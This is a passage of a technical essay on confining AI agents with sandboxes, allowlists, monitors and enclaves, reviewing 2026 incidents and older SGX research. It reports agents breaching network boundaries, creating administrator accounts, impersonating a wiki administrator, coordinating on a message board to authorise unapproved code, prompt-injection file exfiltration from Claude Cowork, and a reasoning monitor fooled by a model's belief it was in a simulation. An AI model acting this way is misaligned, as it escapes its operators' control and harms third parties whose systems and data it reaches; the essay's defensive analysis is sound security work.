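OpenAI's agents had to break through a boundary to reach the internet, but someone had set up Claude's test machines with an open connection. Stronger virtual machines, or fewer flaws in the software around them, would therefore not have prevented Anthropic's incidents. In July, Anthropic classed them as closer to operational failures than to model failures for this reason. It has since partly revised that view, after further experiments suggested that the models had read the evidence in a biased way, favouring the conclusion that the internet they had reached was simulated. In a replica of one exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

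Anthropic still believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the isolation had been in place. That seems right, since the models used only an open connection. But the incidents don't show how well the intended sandbox would have contained a model that tried to break it.

### What a fail-safe default would have required

The earliest Anthropic case dates from January, and nobody noticed it until August. Saltzer and Schroeder expected excess permissions to go unnoticed in this way. The first two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not detected the intrusion either.

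With a fail-safe default, a test machine has no route to the internet unless someone deliberately creates one. Before each test, a program inside the sandbox tries to connect to the outside, and the test starts only if the program runs and fails to connect. Anthropic wrote in its prompts that there was no internet access, but this did nothing to enforce the restriction.

OpenAI's case needed more than adding a boundary, because its containers already had one. Artifactory would have had to refuse every destination that was not on an allowlist of package registries. A separate firewall would have had to enforce the same list, so that an agent that took control of Artifactory still couldn't reach anything else. The fail-safe rule also has to apply to staff, so that a test stops unless they have a reason to let it continue. On 27 June, staff let the test continue because they saw no reason to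 stop it.

These measures cost money and cause inconvenience. Some packages will be missing, some tests will fail to start, and some false alarms will interrupt expensive runs. Refusing an agent's request can also lead it to look for a way around the refusal, unlike an ordinary program, which reports an error and stops. The note of 12 May came from an agent that could not get a file. Four days earlier, another agent had tried to misuse Artifactory because its spreadsheet task linked to documents it couldn't open. These agents had learned to keep trying, and the early Opus 4.6 apparently looked for an acceptable way to give up but didn't find one. A sandbox that refuses more requests should therefore provide one.

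### Instructions that pass between sandboxes

Green worries that even if a laboratory does all of this and closes every route to the internet, agents in separate sandboxes can still pass harmful instructions to one another. One agent's output often becomes another's input when people divide work among agents. Green cites evidence from OpenAI's alignment group that models will propagate self-replicating prompt injections, which are planted instructions that also get the model to copy them to where other models will read them. Green notes that nobody has yet seen one in the wild.

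An agent using the July message board was about to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems but paused after noticing that its instructions covered only the test target. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation and went ahead. Some agents that read the board refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

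Agents can communicate through systems that don't belong to the laboratory. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) counts three major incidents of agents evading their sandboxes by early September. In the latest to become public, Techdirt reports, OpenAI agents had taken over an old German-language wiki and used it to collaborate on tasks. From 26 May, they made some of their edits under a name that imitated an administrator's.

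Perhaps the best reply to Green is that designers of a good sandbox already assume the agent inside it is hostile. If another agent's message turns that agent hostile, the sandbox is no less secure, because the supervisor still permits only what it permitted before. On this view, the agents reached Hugging Face because Artifactory was connected to the internet, not because they exchanged messages. Without that connection, they could have kept plotting on their message board but would not have left OpenAI's network.

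This works for a single agent, but connected agents can combine their permissions. For example, one agent may be able to read patient records but have no network access, while another has network access but no records. If the first can send messages to the second, the records can leak, although neither agent's policy allows it. Policy writers have to judge the policies together, as if they belonged to a single agent.

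Connected agents also share what they find. If each of 100 agents has a 1% chance of discovering a flaw in its boundary (an invented figure), the chance that at least one discovers it is 63%. A discovery that would probably let out one isolated agent lets out all 100 if they share a message board. Sandboxing can still work despite Green's worry, but it has to confine the whole group of agents that can reach one another.

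### What the laboratories changed

OpenAI first responded on 20 July by blocking ExploitGym from running, disabling 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages, and deleting 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. It later removed Artifactory from the research environment. It put every workload there in a small virtual machine and at first denied them all outbound network access. By 25 July it had stopped all use and training of the research model.

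OpenAI's permanent design now bars high-risk workloads from any internet access, whether direct or "transitive" (through another service that has it). They may use a cache of internet content only where a specific workflow needs it. Two separate layers of network control, one at the sandbox and one at the cluster, enforce these limits. OpenAI is also adding controls to stop workloads from changing their own network boundaries, as agents did on 19 July when they created new public entry points that may have exposed part of OpenAI's internal systems.

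OpenAI also reversed the default for human responders, who must now pause the activity after a severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule would presumably have stopped the test on 27 June, because the responders had already confirmed that the activity was real. OpenAI is building a mechanism to end a test automatically if nobody responds.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) concedes that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic moved its riskier internal security tests to stronger isolation and asked its outside testers to use a hardened sandbox with no internet access by default. The only permitted connection is to the model, and the keys for that connection stay outside the sandbox. Testers must verify the configuration before every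 evaluation, confirm that the task has a solution, and phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of as claims about the environment.

Anthropic also asks its partners to let the model try to break out of the sandbox beforehand, under close supervision and with the internet disconnected. Outsiders have few other ways to judge such a boundary. Whiteley (2026) argues in *The AI escape is a red herring* that the real problem is being unable to tell a good sandbox from a bad one. Sabin (2026) reports in *Forget the sandbox* that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has likewise called for AI systems with "limits we can test". A failed escape is useful evidence, but only about the model and configuration tested, and nobody knew about the two flaws that mattered most at OpenAI until agents found them.

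Both companies now also rely more on monitoring. OpenAI requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or in a test. It estimates that its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI refined its methods with knowledge of the incident, so they may work less well on the next one. A comparable check at Anthropic was more worrying. Its live blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably, but a monitor that reviews written reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's conclusion that the environment was simulated. Removing the network connection blocks an agent regardless of its reasoning.

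Incidents have continued despite the changes. In late September, about a month after OpenAI published its plan, it paused reinforcement learning on its latest internal model. According to Green, an agent had reached a remote chatbot through the internet's address lookup system, which normally converts website names into numerical addresses. In October, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations after finding that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. During the suspension, Anthropic doesn't have to judge which tests are safe to connect, but it can't run any that need the live web.

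## Data and commands that leave through permitted channels

OpenAI's agents reached the internet by finding flaws in a package service they were allowed to use. A permitted channel can also cause harm when every part of the sandbox works as designed. The best-documented case is Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) is the main account of it and covers the design and several risks the company missed.

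### How Anthropic contained Cowork

Cowork reads, edits and creates files in a folder the user picks. Most of its users aren't programmers and can't judge whether a shell command is safe, so Anthropic wanted a boundary that didn't depend on their approval. The first version ran the whole agent in a virtual machine on the user's computer, using the hypervisor that comes with macOS or Windows.

Anthropic *mounted* the chosen folder and Claude's settings folder in the virtual machine, so they appeared inside it but remained on the host. The agent was supposed to see nothing else on the host. Cowork can mount a folder as read-only, read-write, or in a mode that lets the agent write but not delete. The last mode probably protects less than its name suggests, because an agent that can write to a file can usually replace its contents.

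The user's credentials stayed in the host's keychain, the operating system's protected store for passwords and keys. The virtual machine received only a token with reduced rights for the current session, which Anthropic could revoke without affecting the user's login. A proxy checked outgoing connections against an allowlist. Anthropic accepted that a compromised agent could damage the shared folder, but meant to keep it from reaching anything else until the user connected other services.

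### A leak to an approved address

The allowlist had to include the address of Anthropic's API because Cowork can't work without it. Other Anthropic customers use the same address, and the API stores uploaded files in whichever account the request's key belongs to. An attacker could therefore hide instructions in a document, along with a key to the attacker's own account. Once the document was in the shared folder, Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to that account. The proxy allowed the upload because the destination was on the allowlist.

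Two days after Claude Cowork launched in January 2026, PromptArmor, a company that sells AI security, published *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, which describes a test attack that obtained a loan document containing parts of Social Security numbers. The attacker needed no access to the victim's computer and no flaw in the virtual machine, and no step required the user's approval. The test used Claude Haiku, a small model, but Opus 4.5, which resists planted instructions better, leaked customer records in a second test.

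According to PromptArmor, the researcher Johann Rehberger had already reported the weakness in Claude.ai, and Anthropic had acknowledged it but not fixed it. PromptArmor also thought it was unreasonable to tell ordinary users to watch for signs of planted instructions.

Anthropic fixed this with a second proxy, inside the virtual machine, that intercepts requests to the API. It passes only requests that carry the session token issued to that virtual machine, so it rejects requests that use an attacker's key. It also blocks request headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere. Anthropic put this check inside the virtual machine because its servers cannot distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's.

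An agent that took over the virtual machine's kernel could presumably interfere with a proxy in that location. The proxy does stop the leak that PromptArmor demonstrated, in which the agent had only ordinary rights.

### What an allowlist entry permits

Anthropic now treats each allowlist entry as permission to use every function that a program can reach at that address. It had previously thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations. The entry for Anthropic's API originally allowed uploads to any Anthropic account. The token check fixed this by restricting requests to the user's own session, so uploads no longer go to an account that a stranger can read.

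Other allowed addresses need the same scrutiny. Pluto Security lists the code-hosting site GitHub and two public package registries among the addresses that Cowork allowed for business customers. Many people have accounts on these services, so approving the address does not limit who can receive the data. Pluto Security also describes web search as a way around all three layers of Cowork's network controls.

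An allowlist entry can be narrower than a whole address. Vercel, a cloud company, sells a sandbox for agents' code with a firewall on the host, outside the virtual machine. Tuttle (2026), writing for Vercel in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, explains that customers can set the firewall to add a password only to certain types of request or to requests for a certain part of a service. The agent might then be able to submit results but not read anything back, and the password never enters the virtual machine.

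The firewall has to decrypt a request to apply a rule that distinguishes between operations. For an ordinary entry, it reads only the destination's name from the unencrypted start of the connection. Finer rules let less through, but they also add code to the trusted computing base.

### When the user gives the harmful instruction

Harmful instructions can come from the user as well as from a document, as they did in the Cowork leak. In an internal exercise Anthropic ran in February 2026, a researcher emailed an employee a prompt, as a colleague might, and persuaded the employee to run it in Claude Code. The prompt read like routine set-up instructions but included a step to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 attempts with this prompt.

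Anthropic's defences within the model rely on the user's intent, and here the user had supplied the instruction. Those defences do much better against instructions planted in other material. On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, a single attack on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeds about 0.1% of the time, and the rate rises to 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts. The exercise's 96% comes from repeating one prompt, so it isn't comparable with these rates, and it doesn't measure how often employees fall for such emails. The exercise does show that good results against planted instructions are little evidence of how the model will handle instructions the user has pasted in.

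Anthropic observes that a human contractor would have followed the same script. It concludes that only the environment can reliably stop this attack, by keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach or blocking the connection. By default, Claude Code's built-in sandbox lets the agent read files but denies it network access, so stopping the attack would have depended mostly on the network rule.

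After the exercise, staff shared the working prompt on Slack, the company's messaging service, and someone pointed out that some of Anthropic's internal agents read Slack. The team added a distinctive string to the discussion so that it would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

### Files that programs outside the sandbox run

An agent can also send commands out of its sandbox by writing a file that another program later acts on. In July 2026 the security company Pillar published seven ways to get past the sandboxes of four coding tools: Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026), in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, report that in almost every case the agent did not have to break the sandbox directly.

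Such tools usually let the agent change files in the project folder while protecting the rest of the computer. But many project files contain instructions for other programs, such as which tasks an editor should run or which copy of Python it should use. The editor's extensions often act on these files outside the sandbox. An attacker can exploit this by hiding a request in the project's documentation. If the agent follows the request and writes one of these files, which the sandbox's policy allows, a trusted program can then run a harmful command.

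Some sandboxes also relied on the names of commands and folders. Codex let a Git command that normally only reads run without approval, and didn't check for options that could make it do more. Cursor protected Git's settings by their location, but a Git folder can have a different name from the usual one. In another case, the agents could reach Docker, a background service that runs containers, and Docker could do things on the host that the agents could not. One of Antigravity's sandboxes allowed whatever its rules did not forbid, the arrangement that Saltzer and Schroeder warned against.

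The vendors responded very differently. Miner (2026), in *The Agent Stayed in the Sandbox. The Command Still Ran*, gives the position in December:

| Product | What the sandbox failed to account for | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Commands in a project's settings | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
| Cursor | A Git folder under another name | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
| Cursor | A Python program that an extension ran | Fixed in version 3.1.2 |
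| Codex | A "safe" Git command with unsafe options | Fixed in version 0.95.0 |
| Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI | Access to Docker | Cursor fixed it; OpenAI called the report informational; the Gemini CLI team pointed to its documentation |
| Antigravity | A project task that the editor ran | Google lowered the severity; no fix listed |
| Antigravity | A macOS sandbox that allowed actions by default | Google lowered the severity; no fix listed |

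Google accepted both Antigravity reports as valid but considered the attacks difficult, because a developer must first trust a project that contains hidden instructions. Pillar replied that developers take this risk every day, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*. Anthropic supports Pillar's point, reporting that developers install packages from untrusted sources several times a week.

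Such packages can already run harmful code, but an agent adds danger because it also acts on text that a developer would only have read, such as a bug report or a log. This makes Google's position hard to defend for a tool that people use because it reads such material for them.

The obvious remedy is to stop the agent from changing files that control other programs. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* requires this for the agent's own configuration files, even inside the project folder, and would not let the user approve an exception. But it is hard to list every file that matters. One of the Cursor flaws involved a settings file in the format of Claude Code, a competing product, and the renamed Git folder bypassed a rule based on names.

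NVIDIA also recommends running the whole editor and everything it starts inside the sandbox. This works without a complete list, because a helper program that runs commands from a harmful file then has no more access than the agent. It is less convenient because helpers often need resources outside the sandbox, and it stops protecting the user once someone opens the project elsewhere.

Anthropic had a similar problem in Claude Code. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, it received three reports of project files that could cause code to run before the user had agreed to trust the project. Claude Code read the project's settings during start-up, before asking the user whether to trust the project. It now waits for the user's answer before reading or running them.

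### Faults in the checkpoint

Anthropic concludes from its own incidents that mature components, such as hypervisors and system-call filters, held up while the parts it built itself failed, so it recommends being wary of custom components. Two months later, another flaw in Cowork supported this advice but undercut Anthropic's claim that the agent could reach only the shared folder.

The security company Accomplish AI showed in July that an agent in a local Cowork session could read and write files across a Mac. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials*, the virtual machine had a writable connection to the host's whole file system, which only the virtual machine's administrator was supposed to use. A Linux kernel flaw let the agent gain administrator access and then reach anything the Mac's user could, including cloud credentials.

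Accomplish AI estimated that about 500,000 users were exposed. Anthropic closed the report as "informative" without fixing the flaw directly, though the next version of Cowork ran in the cloud by default. The agent didn't have to defeat the Mac's hypervisor because Anthropic had made all the user's files reachable from inside the virtual machine and relied on the machine's own kernel to restrict access to them. Relying on that kernel is a poor choice when the agent inside may take it over.

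The firewall in Vercel's product was in the right place but did not cover every route out. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reports on research by the security start-up AIR, published in October. AIR found that an agent could use the way servers handle digital certificates to make an approved server contact an unapproved one. Data could leave through that second connection, which did not pass through the sandbox's firewall.

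The attacker had to control both the code in the sandbox and a server outside it. Vercel told AIR that it needed time to develop a fix. AIR had found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw, but could not rule it out. Two months earlier, Tuttle had warned that untrusted code needs only one overlooked network path to escape containment. Putting the firewall in an enclave would protect it from tampering, but would not help here, because nobody had tampered with it and the rule it enforced considered only the first connection.

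Docker's sandbox for coding agents had a different fault. Docker holds the developer's keys outside the sandbox and adds them to approved requests, much as Vercel does. When a developer approved an add-on, Docker recorded its permitted destinations but did not check them again on later runs. According to SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026), a malicious update to the add-on could redirect requests to an attacker's server, and Docker would send the real key there. Docker did not log that it had added the key.

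The flaw affected keys for 13 services, including OpenAI, GitHub and Anthropic, until Docker fixed it on 30 November. Keeping keys outside the sandbox protects them only if the checkpoint verifies where it sends them. Saltzer and Schroeder's suspicion of reusing earlier checks applies here.

### Less visibility for the user's employer

Many companies install endpoint detection and response software, which monitors programs on employees' computers for signs of attack. This software could not monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine, and it registered everything the agent did there as the activity of a single hypervisor process. Anthropic acknowledges that the isolation that contained Claude also prevented this monitoring.

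In May, Anthropic offered administrators event logs that they could retrieve afterwards, and conceded that this was not live monitoring. It has since added a stream of events that business customers can send to their own monitoring tools, according to its *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*. Harmonic Security's *Securing Claude Cowork* (2026) reports that Enterprise customers have also been able to retrieve full session transcripts since 26 August.

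These records are useful, but they come from Anthropic's product rather than an independent monitor. They may also miss a leak through a permitted channel. Anthropic warns that when planted instructions lead an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised request. An enclave would make independent monitoring even harder.

### Moving the agent's main loop

Isolation also made Cowork less reliable. An agent's main loop is the program that sends the conversation to the model, receives actions in return and has them carried out. Cowork's loop originally ran inside the virtual machine, so Cowork was unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the loop onto the host and kept only code execution inside the virtual machine. Claude could then answer the user and help find the fault even when the virtual machine didn't start.

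Shell commands and code that Claude writes still run in the virtual machine, behind its file and network controls. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* says that if the virtual machine is unavailable, these commands return an error while file and web tools keep working. Code execution therefore fails safe, which Claude Code's sandbox does not do by default.

The move removed the hypervisor's protection from everything else. The loop now reads and writes files in connected folders and fetches web pages directly from the user's computer. Anthropic limits these actions with approval prompts, administrators' policies and the network allowlist, all of which depend on the desktop application working correctly. It also moved local tool servers, which connect Claude to other programs, out of the virtual machine because they were hard to audit there and some needed access to local databases.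 Administrators can disable these servers.

Anthropic says that moving the loop had minimal security impact. This is reasonable for code execution, but seems to understate the risk for the product as a whole. Anthropic had considered the original design stronger because no process outside the virtual machine could grant the agent an exception. The loop now runs outside it and can grant exceptions for file and web tools, which it in effect supervises. Code in the virtual machine can't easily tamper with the loop, but the loop is part of a large application that handles untrusted text and has the user's own access to the computer. A mistake in its checks could expose much more than the shared folder.

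Most individual users no longer face this trade-off. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on web, desktop, and mobile* states that since 6 October 2026, new Cowork tasks on individual plans run in the cloud, and users cannot choose otherwise. The loop and the code share a temporary sandbox on Anthropic's servers, and the proxy that filters their traffic sits outside it, where the agent can't reconfigure it. An agent that escaped would reach Anthropic's infrastructure instead of the user's computer. It could still request files from connected folders while the desktop application was open, and Anthropic's servers now process any file the agent opens. Chip makers designed enclaves for users who don't want to trust the servers that process their data.

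## Why an enclave alone does not confine the code inside it

An enclave protects any code loaded into it, including hostile code. Researchers worked out most of the consequences between 2016 and 2019, using Intel's SGX, before language-model agents existed in their present form. SGX protects only part of a process, so an SGX enclave always sits inside an ordinary program. That program loads the enclave, calls its functions and makes *system calls* (requests to the kernel, such as to open a file or send data) for it.

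### What a hostile enclave could do

Because an SGX enclave can't make system calls itself, some experts thought a hostile one posed little threat. It could apparently do only what the surrounding program was written to do for it, and anyone could inspect that program. An earlier demonstration of ransomware in an enclave had indeed needed the surrounding program to carry out its requests.

In *Practical Enclave Malware with Intel SGX*, Schwarz, Weiser and Gruss (2019) built an enclave that took control of an honest program without its cooperation. They assumed that the program had no flaws of its own, used some of the standard defences against takeover, and communicated with the enclave through a narrow interface, perhaps a single function. After the takeover, the enclave could do anything the program could. On a typical personal computer, that is enough to steal documents or encrypt them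 for ransom, send phishing emails in the user's name, or help flood a website with traffic.

SGX protects in only one direction. The processor stops the host program from reading the enclave's memory, but it lets the enclave read and write the host program's memory so that the two can exchange data. In Intel's threat model, the enclave is completely trusted and everything else is untrusted. That suits a customer who runs their own code on a rented server, but not someone who buys a game with a copy-protection enclave or a developer who adds another company's video decoder to an application, because they may not have good reason to trust an enclave that another company wrote.

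The enclave in this attack gained the program's rights, not the kernel's. It would have achieved much less inside a program with few rights.

### Why nobody could inspect the code

Antivirus software can examine a program before or while it runs, but SGX is designed to prevent anyone from examining a running enclave. Examining the enclave beforehand doesn't help much either, because an attacker can distribute a harmless-looking enclave that later receives encrypted code and decrypts it internally. Attestation has the same gap because it covers only the harmless software present at the start.

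Intel's approval process was not much of an obstacle. According to Schwarz and colleagues, Intel approved developers' signing keys without inspecting individual enclaves, and developers could use an approved key to sign any enclave. A student told the researchers that such a key was easy to get. The next version of SGX allowed people to launch enclaves without Intel's approval.

Other researchers have suggested watching what goes in and out of an enclave, but this raises false alarms and misses some attacks. Another idea was to build a scanner into every enclave. *Towards Efficiently Establishing Mutual Distrust Between Host Application and Enclave for SGX* (2020) objects that someone would have to vouch for the scanner and that it would enlarge the trusted computing base. Intel could also have let approved antivirus products read enclave memory, but that would have broken SGX's main guarantee.

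An operator who puts an agent in an enclave can build logging into the enclave's software beforehand, but can't look inside later if the logging is inadequate.

### Confining the process around the enclave

Later in 2019, the same three researchers and a colleague published *SGXJail* (Weiser, Mayr and colleagues, 2019), a defence that doesn't require anyone to inspect the enclave. It moves the enclave out of the main program and into a separate process that contains little else and has no access to the main program's memory. The two exchange function calls and results through a small shared area, and the kernel allows the enclave's process only two system calls, one for coordinating with the main program and one for exiting.

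A hostile enclave can still take over the process around it. Weiser and colleagues considered preventing this but judged that prevention would be too slow. Instead, they run the enclave in a process that has no user data and almost no rights, so an attacker gains almost nothing by taking over that process.

SGXJail makes calls into the enclave take about 41% longer but doesn't slow computation inside it. The total overhead was below 3% in a test with 10,000 calls out of the enclave for each second of work inside it, and about 20% in the most demanding cases. Developers have to recompile the main program but not the enclave. Enclaves that directly access the main program's memory no longer work, by design.

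SGXJail can't protect the user's files if the main program gives the enclave functions that are too powerful. For example, if one function opens any file the enclave names, the enclave can read all the user's files without breaking a rule, much as Cowork's agent could upload files to an approved address. SGXJail also doesn't stop an enclave from wasting processor time, for example by mining cryptocurrency, and it blocks only some of the leaks that arise from shared hardware.

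It also relies on the kernel to keep the two processes apart. That is reasonable on a user's own computer, but not on a rented server when the customer distrusts both the machine and the code in the enclave.

### Ryoan: protection in both directions

*Ryoan* (Hunt, Zhu and colleagues, 2016) had described a system for that customer three years earlier. In one of its examples, a customer wants a genetics company to predict disease risks from their health data, and the company uses Amazon's machine-learning service for part of the work. The customer trusts neither the companies' programs nor the machines they run on. A program might even help the owner of its machine steal the data.

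Each Ryoan enclave contains a sandbox, which everyone trusts, and a *module*, the untrusted program that does the work. The enclave protects the sandbox from the machine, and the sandbox keeps the module from leaking the data. A request is processed as follows:

1. The sandbox checks the module's code before running it, using Google's Native Client. Code that passes can reach only its own memory and can't make system calls except through the sandbox. The module also can't create new code while it runs.
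2. The module loads what it needs, such as a virus database. It can use files and the network at this point because it hasn't seen any of the customer's data.
3. The customer uses attestation to check that the enclave started with the genuine sandbox, and sends the request over an encrypted connection.
4. The sandbox reads the whole request into the enclave's memory and cuts the module off from the operating system. From then on, the module can use only files that the sandbox keeps in that memory.
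5. The module writes its answer. The sandbox pads or cuts it to a length that depends only on the length of the request, and sends it on.
6. The sandbox restores the module's memory to its state before the request arrived.

These rules turn much of what Lampson asked for in 1973 into working software. Each rule closes a different path for leaks:

| Rule | Leak it blocks | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| No system calls once the request has arrived | Encoding data in the order or details of the calls, which the machine's owner can see | The module and all its data must fit in memory |
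| One request at a time, then a reset | Collecting secrets over many requests and leaking them slowly | Extra work after every request |
| Answer length fixed in advance | Encoding data in the length of the answer | Padding, and lost text if an answer is too long |
| Processing time fixed in advance | Encoding data in the moment the module finishes | Every request takes as long as the slowest one |

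Resetting is practical only because the sandbox restores a saved copy of the module's memory instead of restarting the module. One of the test programs, a virus scanner, took 24 seconds to load its database and about an eighth of a second to process an email. If it had restarted for every email, loading would have taken nearly 200 times as long as processing. Restoring the saved copy took less than 10 milliseconds.

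Hunt and colleagues describe the rule on processing time but leave implementing it for future work. A module in their prototype can therefore still leak information by varying when it finishes, though only once per request. They also describe a rule with less overhead, which rounds the processing time up to one of a few fixed durations. With eight possible durations, a module can leak at most three bits per request, since log₂ 8 = 3.

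The reset makes this small leak less useful. A module with no memory and no random numbers leaks the same three bits each time it receives the same data. With random numbers, it can leak a different part each time, so a customer who keeps sending the same file could eventually expose all of it. Ryoan therefore lets the customer deny a module random numbers.

Ryoan also handles chains of modules from different companies. It labels data by whose secrets it contains, and the label passes to any module that reads the data. A module that has read another party's secrets loses access to files and the network, and it can't remove that party's label. This would help with agents that combine their permissions, because an agent with network access would lose that access when it received another agent's patient records.

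Ryoan slowed the test programs by between 27% and 419%. Image recognition, which took about two seconds per picture, slowed the least. The health predictions slowed the most because each took only about a millisecond, so the fixed overhead of each request made up most of the total time. These figures are partly estimates, because no available processor yet had all the SGX features that Ryoan needed.

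### What Ryoan leaves open

A hostile module can still send signals through its pattern of memory or cache use, which the host can observe. Hunt and colleagues concede that such hardware leaks defeat Ryoan's goals, and they leave the fixes to others. The sandbox and the module also share one enclave, so only software separates them. If the code checker has a flaw, a module could take over the sandbox, and the processor would then protect the module's control of it. *Stockade* (2021) criticises software sandboxes inside enclaves as heavy and proposes hardware changes instead.

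Ryoan's rules fit a program that receives a question and returns an answer. An agent usually has to act partway through a task, for example by fetching a web page or by writing and running a program, and Ryoan's rules forbid both. The rules would fit the language model behind the agent better. Software that uses a model often sends it the whole conversation with each request, so the model can work without keeping any memory between requests.

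Even there, Ryoan would protect only secrecy. It doesn't check that a module works correctly, so a hostile model could still return a harmful command. If the agent's software then ran it, the damage would happen outside Ryoan's control.

### An agent with the only keys to its account

In 2024 the AI company Nous Research and Flashbots, a research group that works on the Ethereum blockchain, used an enclave to keep an agent's operators out. Nous Research's *setting your pet rock free* describes how the agent, TEE_HEE, had sole control of an account on the social network X. The project's code repository, *Setting Your Pet Rock Free* (2024), by Nous Research and the Flashbots project Teleport, dates from 29 October that year.

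The developers wanted to prove that no human was writing the agent's posts. They had in mind Truth Terminal, a chatbot that started posting in June 2024 and, according to Hu, Liu and Rong (2025), became the first AI "crypto millionaire". Nous Research objected that Truth Terminal's creator also had the account's password, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the chatbot or its creator had decided what to post.

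TEE_HEE ran in a confidential virtual machine on Intel's TDX. Its software logged in to an email account and the X account, replaced both passwords with ones it generated inside the enclave, and removed every other way in, such as linked phone numbers and open sessions. It also generated the key to an Ethereum wallet. The software produced the processor's attestation, which included the name of the X account, only after changing the password. Anyone who had audited the published code could therefore check that the agent alone controlled the account. The agent then posted every 30 minutes.

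The operators gave up the ability to log in to the virtual machine, read the new passwords, or change the agent's code or memory. They also couldn't post from the account or delete what the agent had posted.

They could still switch the machine off, and they had programmed the enclave to reveal the account's credentials to them seven days after launch. The language model was outside the enclave too. The agent sent its requests to OpenRouter, a service that forwards them to models, and Nous Research acknowledges that it had to trust OpenRouter to do this faithfully. Anyone who could alter the model's answers could have controlled what the agent posted without tampering with the enclave.

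The enclave did not restrict what the agent posted or whom it paid. If TEE_HEE had posted something harmful, X could have removed the post, but for a week the operators could have responded only by stopping the agent.

TEE_HEE was meant to have exclusive control of its account for only a week. The developers were still changing the code on 7 November, nine days after they created the repository, but it is unclear whether they took the account back. The broader idea spread, and Hu and colleagues describe how ElizaOS, an open-source framework, made the technology behind agents such as Truth Terminal widely available.

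### The host can stop an enclave but cannot correct it

The operators could still switch TEE_HEE off because TEEs do not guarantee availability. Hunt and colleagues note that an operating system can pause or stop an SGX enclave but cannot return it to an earlier state. Stopping the enclave works even if the agent doesn't cooperate and nobody understands what it is doing.

The host can cut the enclave's network connection or stop the enclave completely, but it can't remove a bad instruction from the agent's memory or take back a single password. Stopping the agent also doesn't undo the posts and payments it has already made. If the only copy of a password is in the enclave's memory, the operators may lose the account for good by switching off the machine, which gives them a reason to hesitate. TEE_HEE's seven-day release doesn't solve this, because the enclave has to keep running until the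 seven days are over.

Whoever controls the machine can stop an enclave, but they may not be the person who wants it stopped. Nous Research could stop TEE_HEE because it ran on a single machine. If the developers had copied its keys into enclaves on machines with different owners, every owner would have had to shut it down. An agent that takes over a host can also stop its supervisor's enclave there, which is one more reason to make the supervisor the agent's only route out.

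### From SGX to TDX

Intel introduced SGX in 2015 and dropped it from desktop and laptop processors with the 12th generation, as HardenedVault's *Intel SGX deprecation review* (2022) recounts. This mostly removed the danger that a game or media player might bring a hostile enclave onto a home computer. SGX remained in Intel's Xeon server processors. When the fourth Xeon generation introduced TDX, Intel presented it as an addition to SGX, not a replacement, according to SecurityWeek.

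That changed in October 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Intel will end SGX after its next server processor and concentrate on TDX, partly to serve AI agents. *Intel Diamond Rapids shows signs of life in SC26 demo* (Roach, 2026) gives 2027 as the launch year for that processor. Intel plans to support existing SGX machines into the early 2030s. LeMagIT's *Processeurs : Intel annonce la fin de son chiffrement historique* (2026) describes the decision as an implicit admission that Intel's rival AMD had made the better choice for cloud companies.

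TDX protects a whole virtual machine, which makes it easier to move existing applications into an enclave, as Intel points out. TDX also removes the weakness that Schwarz and colleagues exploited, because a virtual machine doesn't share a program's memory the way an SGX enclave does. To attack the host, code in a TDX enclave has to get through the hypervisor or the virtual devices, as Dinaburg's agent did.

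In another respect, hostile code has more freedom under TDX. An SGX enclave relies on the surrounding program to make every system call for it, which gives SGXJail a place to intervene. A confidential virtual machine has its own operating system and usually a network card, so an agent inside can contact any server that the network allows. This is why TEE_HEE could post to X. The host can still block some destinations, but if the agent encrypts its traffic, the host can't read what it sends to the others.

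## Omega: many agents inside one confidential virtual machine

A supervisor on the host can see little of an agent in a confidential virtual machine, so one solution is to move the supervisor inside. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, which runs many agents, their language model and a supervisor in a single confidential virtual machine. The prototype runs on an AMD server with SEV-SNP and an NVIDIA H100, a graphics processor (GPU) that can also protect its memory from the host.

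Omega is for companies that run agents on rented servers. In one example, an agent reviews employees' private transactions, using a model from one supplier and tools from others. Bodea and colleagues want to hide the data from the cloud provider, let the customer check each supplier's component, and restrict what the agents do. They call the protection that a confidential virtual machine provides "reverse sandboxing" and acknowledge that this protection cannot control an agent's behaviour.

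### Three privilege levels

SEV-SNP lets the owner of a confidential virtual machine divide its memory into four ranked privilege levels, according to *SoK* (2025), a review of such machines in public clouds. The processor records what each level may do with each page of memory, so code at a low level can't read or change memory reserved for a higher one. Omega uses three levels:

- At the top is a small monitor. It records which software the machine started with and sets the lower levels' permissions.
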